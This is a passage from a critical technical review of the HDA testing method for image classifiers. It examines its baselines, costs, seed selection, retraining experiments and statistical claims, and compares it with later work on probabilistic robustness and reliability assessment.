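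Compared with PGD, HDA testing lowers FID by about a third on CIFAR-10 and CelebA but by only 12% on SVHN, where coverage-guided testing comes within 3% of HDA's FID. The reductions on the two greyscale datasets look enormous, but Huang et al. computed those FIDs with their own autoencoder. The MNIST figure of 0.042 is also unstable. In the earlier comparison of quality scores, the same kind of search with MSE scored 0.667 on MNIST, close to PGD's 0.696, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

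PGD finds stronger failures than HDA testing, meaning that the wrong label leads by a larger margin. On MNIST, the average loss was 10.2 for PGD and 1.6 for HDA testing. HDA testing has a lower loss because its objective also includes visual quality.

### How strong were the baselines?

PGD took ten steps of 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.078. A search starting at the seed therefore could not reach the edge of the ball on MNIST, where the radius is 0.1, and fell just short on Fashion-MNIST, where the radius is 0.08. More steps would probably have raised PGD's success rate on MNIST. AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks used in a later experiment, succeeded for 78.7% of random MNIST seeds, almost twice PGD's rate.

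PGD is also a weak baseline for visual quality because it isn't designed to keep its changes small within the ball. A stronger baseline would be a minimum-distance attack, such as the one Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. It searches for the smallest change that fools a model by combining a loss much like J with the squared distance from the seed. With MSE as its quality score, HDA testing has almost the same objective but searches without gradients. Huang and colleagues neither ran nor cited this attack.

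The paper's figures suggest that HDA testing could have found smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, the wrong label led by 33 points on average in the images HDA testing produced. A minimum-distance search can stop when the wrong label is barely ahead, which usually takes less alteration. The experiments therefore show that a search designed to keep changes small produces less visible ones than searches that are not, but they do not establish whether HDA testing is a particularly good way to find small changes.

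### What the search costs

A full run of HDA testing evaluates up to 500,000 images per seed (1,000 × 500), while PGD takes ten gradient steps. Huang and colleagues report that, with selected seeds, HDA testing took an average of 204 seconds on MNIST and 709 seconds on CIFAR-10, while PGD took 0.03 and 9.7 seconds. HDA testing was faster than coverage-guided testing on four datasets but slower on MNIST, where coverage-guided testing took 81 seconds.

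Speed matters less if the tester cannot see inside the model, because PGD then can't run. The natural comparison would be with other attacks that need only a model's outputs, such as GenAttack, which also uses a genetic algorithm. The paper cites GenAttack but does not compare against it. Half a million evaluations per seed would be impractical for a model behind a paid or rate-limited interface.

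### Comparison with other distribution-aware methods

Huang and colleagues compared HDA testing with OODA testing, which filters out unlikely images, and FODA testing, which draws new images from a latent space. They made this comparison only on MNIST and SVHN, and counted an image as valid if it passed the autoencoder filter of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa.

| Dataset | Method | Valid failures | Average distance from seed | Distance divided by r | FID |
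|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | OODA | 22.5% | 0.917 | 9.2 | 3.463 |
| MNIST | FODA | 98.5% | 0.558 | 5.6 | 0.158 |
| MNIST | HDA | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.8 | 0.042 |
| SVHN | OODA | 11.3% | 0.811 | 27.0 | 125.1 |
| SVHN | FODA | 100% | 0.252 | 8.4 | 111.7 |
| SVHN | HDA | 100% | 0.029 | 1.0 | 91.1 |

FODA testing nearly matches HDA testing on validity, so the main difference is distance. Beyond r, the true label may have changed, as with the 7 that came to look like a 1, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test without human labellers. But a large distance does not mean the label has changed, since a digit moved sideways by one pixel would also lie far beyond r. Latent-space methods are designed to change shapes and styles, so judging them by pixel distance penalises them for the changes they are meant to make.

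OODA and FODA testing started from randomly chosen seeds, while HDA testing started from its own dense seeds, which the filter is more likely to accept even before they are altered.

On SVHN, the distance for HDA testing is almost at the limit of 0.03. MSE penalises the average change rather than the largest, so the search can still push individual pixels to the edge of the ball.

### Similar does not mean likely

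The larger problem is conceptual: the search uses similarity to the seed in place of probability.

An SVHN image has 3,072 pixel values. One change might raise every value by 0.02, as a slightly longer exposure could. Another might move each value up or down by 0.02, in whichever direction misleads the network. Ignoring clipping at the ends of the scale, both changes have an MSE of 0.0004 and a PSNR of 34 decibels, so the search rates their quality as equal. A camera could easily produce the first change, but ordinary noise is unlikely to produce the second, because thousands of values would have to move in a pattern fitted to one network.

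The smallest changes are not the most likely. If every pixel of a 32 by 32 MNIST image changes by a random amount of up to 0.1, the mean squared error (MSE) is almost always very close to 0.0033. An image with a tenth of that error looks more like the seed, but this kind of noise would almost never produce one.

On MNIST, HDA testing found failures near 68% of the selected seeds, although random noise almost never causes failures there. These are real errors, because the true label is hardly in doubt, and they may reveal weak regions of the model. But the fact that the changes to the images are invisible is not evidence that users will encounter such images.

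Replacing similarity with a real probability is difficult because testers seldom know how inputs vary in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, whose authors include Xingyu Zhao of the HDA paper, address this directly. They note that earlier work on the probability of failure under random changes assumed a known distribution, often uniform or Gaussian. Real noise can depend on the picture, for instance by being stronger in dark areas. They therefore consider a whole set P of possible distributions and report the lowest robustness that any of them gives:

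R(x, y) = min over ω in P of Pr( f(x + ε) = y ), with ε drawn from ω

In their experiments on three image datasets, this gave lower estimates than the usual fixed distributions. The estimate depends on which distributions P contains. If P includes every distribution inside the ball, one of them puts all its weight on a single adversarial example, and the measure becomes ordinary worst-case robustness. A tester therefore still needs some knowledge of the sensors and surroundings to decide which distributions are plausible.

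### Looking for realism in features

Several generators from 2026 change an image's features instead of adding faint noise, in order to make failures realistic. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that small gradient-based perturbations rarely correspond to realistic failures. Their tool, HyNeA, generates a picture with a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step. It then adjusts a small added network until the classifier mislabels the result, with a penalty for moving too far from the first version.

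Weissl and colleagues also asked people to judge the images. In 20 valid responses covering ten ImageNet classes, raters found that 79% of HyNeA's images kept their original label, compared with 29% and 46% for two earlier generators. A tester still could not safely count about one in five of HyNeA's images as a failure. HyNeA needed only about 25 evaluations of the classifier per ImageNet test, but each test took between one and two minutes on average because the method calculates gradients through the diffusion model.

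The same study offers some support for FID. Across different settings of HyNeA, FID correlated closely with human ratings of realism (rank correlation 0.82). That result comes from one generator's images and may not apply to the faint pixel noise in HDA testing.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, stay closer to a given seed. Their tool, LATTE, encodes the seed in a latent space, moves it part of the way towards an image of another class, and decodes the result. It produced 10,000 tests in about 9 seconds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, excluding the time to train the generative model. Its tests were closer to the seeds than those of two competing tools, measured by comparing features from a separate vision network. Duan and colleagues count any change of prediction as a failure, though they acknowledge that it need not be a definite error.

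Feature-based methods also have to trade realism against variety. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled latent codes towards their average before generating tests. Among MNIST images that had passed an SSIM filter, people accepted 44% without this step and 80% with a moderate pull, but the accepted images became more alike. The filter only checked that each image resembled its starting image, which the generator had also made, so a poor starting image could still lead to a poor test.

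## Whether repairing these failures makes a model more robust

Developers look for failures to repair them, usually by training the model further on the failing images with their correct labels. Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on this step. In one, they used HDA testing on models that had already been adversarially trained. In the other, they retrained ordinary models on the failures that different methods had found.

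### Two ways to train on failures

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training instead lowers the average loss on the worst altered version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ r of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is the change made to image x, and y is the correct label. PGD approximates the inner maximum and runs again on every batch of images, so the attack adapts as the network changes.

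Fine-tuning takes less computation. Huang and colleagues added a fixed set of failing images to a trained network's training data and trained it for 10 more epochs (passes through the data), compared with 100 for the original training. These failures were found in the network before the repair, so the procedure doesn't address any new failures that the repair creates.

### Testing models that are already hardened

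On the adversarially trained models, HDA testing found failures for far more seeds than the attacks did:

| Dataset | Seeds with a failure, PGD | Seeds with a failure, AutoAttack | Seeds with a failure, HDA | Density of HDA's seeds relative to PGD's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 4.9% | 36.8% | 5.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20.1% | 26.8% | 90.3% | 3.7 times |
| SVHN | 50.7% | 50.5% | 96.0% | 4.5 times |
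| CIFAR-10 | 45.5% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 9.3 times |
| CelebA | 37.2% | 40.5% | 96.8% | 3.2 times |

Huang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training affects HDA testing less than it affects the attacks. But the density figures show that HDA testing started from seed images chosen by its own ranking, while the attacks started from random ones. The results for ordinary models in the same experiment confirm this, because PGD's success rate on MNIST (42.2%) is exactly the same as its earlier result for random seeds.

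The gap therefore reflects both the choice of seeds and the strength of the search. On ordinary models, when both methods used the selected seeds, PGD found failures for at least as many of them as HDA testing did. PGD would probably also have matched HDA testing on the hardened models if given the selected seeds, but Huang and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their results are better evidence for the ranking than for the search, since they suggest that the ranking can still locate weak spots after hardening.

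Some of the figures also look wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one gradient step where PGD takes ten, yet on the hardened CIFAR-10 models both have the same failure rate (0.455), FID (113.106) and spreads, to three decimals. They also match on the ordinary CelebA models. Two different attacks would hardly ever agree this closely, so a copying error is likely, and the 45.5% for PGD may be unreliable.

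### Retraining on the failures

For the second experiment, Huang and colleagues sampled 10,000 validation seeds from the global distribution and used each testing method to generate images near them. They then fine-tuned ordinary MNIST and SVHN models on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 of those images. The robustness figures below are the share of a separate set of failures that the retrained models labelled correctly.

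| Source of the training images | MNIST robustness, 500 images | MNIST robustness, 50,000 images | SVHN robustness, 500 images | SVHN robustness, 50,000 images | SVHN test accuracy, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.3% | 90.5% | 46.4% | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Coverage-guided | 36.7% | 71.1% | 16.2% | 56.6% | 76.4% |
| OODA | 40.2% | 51.1% | 11.2% | 18.2% | 72.2% |
| FODA | 37.7% | 55.4% | 12.2% | 24.0% | 78.2% |
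| HDA | 89.7% | 99.1% | 51.2% | 91.3% | 80.6% |

Fine-tuning on HDA's failures gives the highest robustness in every column. With 5,000 images it reached 96.7% on MNIST and 86.9% on SVHN, close to its results with 50,000. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing seeds by the distribution is more efficient than choosing them at random. But they did not fine-tune on HDA failures from random seeds, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking or the search produced these results. PGD also gained nothing on SVHN from the extra images, scoring 72.9% with 5,000 and 70.1% with 50,000. The runs with 50,000 images used all 10,000 validation seeds, so the ranking could not have contributed to HDA's lead there.

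On SVHN, the repair reduced test accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6%, which means that errors on 100,000 ordinary images would rise from about 5,100 to 19,400. This is a serious problem for a method meant to prevent the failures that users encounter most. Random noise almost never causes a failure around a typical SVHN image, so the repair prevents rare errors while causing many more on ordinary images. On MNIST, accuracy fell much less, from 98.7% to 98.2%.

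Huang and colleagues say that fine-tuning on HDA's failures reduces accuracy less than fine-tuning on PGD's because HDA's failures are weaker, so the network needs less adjustment to correct them. That is plausible, but much of the loss with PGD seems to come from the fine-tuning procedure itself. When they used PGD for full adversarial training, SVHN accuracy fell only to 90.3%, compared with 63.8% after fine-tuning on 50,000 PGD images. A developer hardening a model with PGD would therefore get a much better result than the fine-tuning baseline suggests.

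### How the experiment measures robustness

The retrained models' robustness score depends heavily on how Huang and colleagues chose the failures for the final test. They searched around the same 10,000 validation seeds again and used the local distribution to select one new failure per seed, which in HDA testing means one that looks like the seed. A model fine-tuned on HDA failures had therefore already trained on the same kind of image, often around the same seed, whereas PGD failures came from around those seeds too but were a different kind of image.

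Every image in the final test had fooled the original model, so the authors set that model's robustness to 0. This differs from the paper's definition of global robustness, under which the original SVHN models would score far above 0 because they label most ordinary images correctly. A rise from 0 to 91.3% means that the retrained model correctly labels most of the test images that fooled the original.

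The test also doesn't include a search for new failures in the repaired models. A network can learn to label one altered image correctly and still fail on another in the same norm ball. In the experiment on hardened models, a new search found failures for 96.0% of the selected SVHN seeds even after full adversarial training. Those were different models and often different seeds, but the result shows why repaired models need to be searched again for failures.

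In their discussion of threats to validity, Huang and colleagues argue that 10,000 inputs sampled from the global distribution, each with a failure selected by the local distribution, are enough to represent global robustness as they define it. They also checked that the models labelled the original seeds correctly, and trained on many failures so that the ordinary images would not outweigh them.

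A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the advantage of training and testing on similar images around the same seeds. The defence is more convincing to a reader who already accepts that the least visible failures matter most, because the test then measures the right thing. But the score's definition allows test failures from any method, so the authors could have repeated the test with failures from PGD, or with random noise around new seeds, to see whether HDA still did better.

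### What the p-values can show

Huang and colleagues used t-tests to compare methods across ten models per dataset. They mistakenly state that a p-value above 0.05 "indicates that the null hypothesis is true", i.e. that two methods have the same average. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equal. A high value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one.

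The authors' comparison of the two vulnerability indicators shows the problem. The indicators' correlations with robustness differed by 0.072 on Fashion-MNIST (p = 0.107) and by 0.065 on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.0004). By the authors' rule, only the CIFAR-10 difference exists, even though it is the smaller of the two. The Fashion-MNIST difference has a higher p-value because the results there varied more between models.

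"Hierarchical distribution-aware testing of deep learning" also describes its tests as paired, meaning they compare two methods model by model. But the t-values for the retraining experiment match the formula for two unrelated groups of ten. One of them is 3,806, because the reported standard deviations are tiny. After fine-tuning on 500 PGD images, for example, MNIST robustness was 46.27% with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, or about two images in 10,000. Networks trained from different random starts rarely agree that closely, and the paper does not explain why these do. In any case, a small p-value doesn't correct for a test that favours one of the methods.

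### Later work on training against random changes

As of spring 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted nine citations of the HDA paper. Xingyu Zhao, one of its authors, has since worked on the closely related question of how to train models so that random changes rarely fool them.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reviews work on probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction survives a random perturbation. This is nearly the same as local robustness in the HDA paper. Zhao argues that it suits benign settings better than worst-case robustness, because developers there only need to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument about training. It proposes protecting against most perturbations instead of all of them, as a compromise between ordinary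 training, which gives accurate but brittle models, and adversarial training, which gives robust but overly cautious ones.

This raises the question of which failure in a norm ball is most worth training on. PGD searches for the one with the highest loss, and HDA testing also favours failures close to the seed. Zhao proposes searching for the one at the centre of the widest region of failures, since random changes are more likely to land in a wider region. A failure almost identical to the seed may lie in a very narrow region, in which case repairing it would prevent few random errors.

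*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Zhao also co-wrote, compares 13 training methods using 229 models, seven datasets and ten network architectures. The methods include AT-PR, which is based on the widest-pocket idea, and CVaR training, which concentrates on the random perturbations with the highest losses. The results below are for CIFAR-10. The robustness columns cover only images that the model labels correctly before any noise, so the last two columns give robustness times accuracy, an estimate of the share of all images that the model labels correctly under noise.

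| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Robustness, noise up to 0.1 | Correct overall, noise up to 0.03 | Correct overall, noise up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 78.6% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
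| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Zhang and colleagues found that standard adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, although it reduced accuracy on unaltered images. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The last two columns give a reason to doubt this. With noise of up to 0.03, the radius in the HDA experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD training leaves the model with more errors overall than ordinary training does. It leaves fewer only when the noise is stronger. Training on random noise is the best of the five for weak noise, but it gives almost no protection against attacks, as AutoAttack reduced that model's accuracy to 0%, compared with 46.3% for the PGD-trained model.

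A newer method makes a different trade. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate failures by a partly random search that favours both a high loss and closeness to the original image. They then give each failure f a training weight that falls as its loss rises:

weight of f ∝ exp(−β · loss of f)

The weighting is meant to stop a few extreme cases from dominating the training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the method reached 80.6% probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale, compared with 77.0% for PGD training, with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. But its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. It is less clear that the weighting causes the gain in probabilistic robustness. With the paper's example β of 0.001, a loss of 10 reduces a failure's weight by just 1%. Removing the weighting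 lowered robustness by 3.1 points with one CIFAR-100 network and made almost no difference with another.

None of these experiments tests HDA's global weighting. They vary the perturbations around each image, and PRBench weights every correctly classified test image equally. PRBench also doesn't include a model trained on HDA failures. The results therefore provide evidence about how to repair a model against local changes, but they cannot show whether repairing the densest regions first would help more.

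### From a repaired model to a safe system

Huang and colleagues present HDA testing as the first part of a loop that Zhao and colleagues outlined in 2021: detect failures, fix them, then assess the model's reliability. The HDA paper covers the first two steps and leaves closing the loop to future work.

The group had already published a method for the third step. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues divide the space of inputs into small cells and estimate the probability that the next input will be misclassified. The estimate is a weighted sum like the one for global robustness, but uses each cell's failure probability instead of its robustness. The method also gives an upper bound at a stated confidence level. In a simple example with two-dimensional points, they used 62,500 cells and estimated an error probability of 0.49%.

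The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this is impossible for the pixels of an image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the authors instead divided a compressed latent space into cells and assessed only the most probable ones. They estimated error probabilities of 3.7% and 23.4%, without confidence bounds. Unweighted averages over the same cells were 10.7% and 23.8%, so weighting by use made a large difference on MNIST and very little on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that the data represent future use and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. For cells with no labelled data, it takes the correct label from a vote of the model's predictions, which fails where the model is mostly wrong.

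Zhao and colleagues summarise their approach as "DL reliability = generalisability × robustness", where DL stands for deep learning. This is the same multiplication as in the last two columns of the table above. Calculating this product before and after retraining would account for the accuracy that the SVHN models lost, which Huang and colleagues' robustness score leaves out.

A reliable classifier is only one component, and Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human oversight. The right measure depends on the system. For flight-control software that runs continuously, engineers usually count failures per hour, while for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant they estimate the probability of failure each time the system has to act. Suppose a classifier and a backup sensor each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their errors are independent,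 both will miss the same hazard about one time in a million, but if fog stops both from working, the risk could be close to one in 1,000. Testing the classifier alone can't distinguish these cases. Zhao lists a full case study, from a model's robustness to a claim about a system's safety, among the field's open problems.
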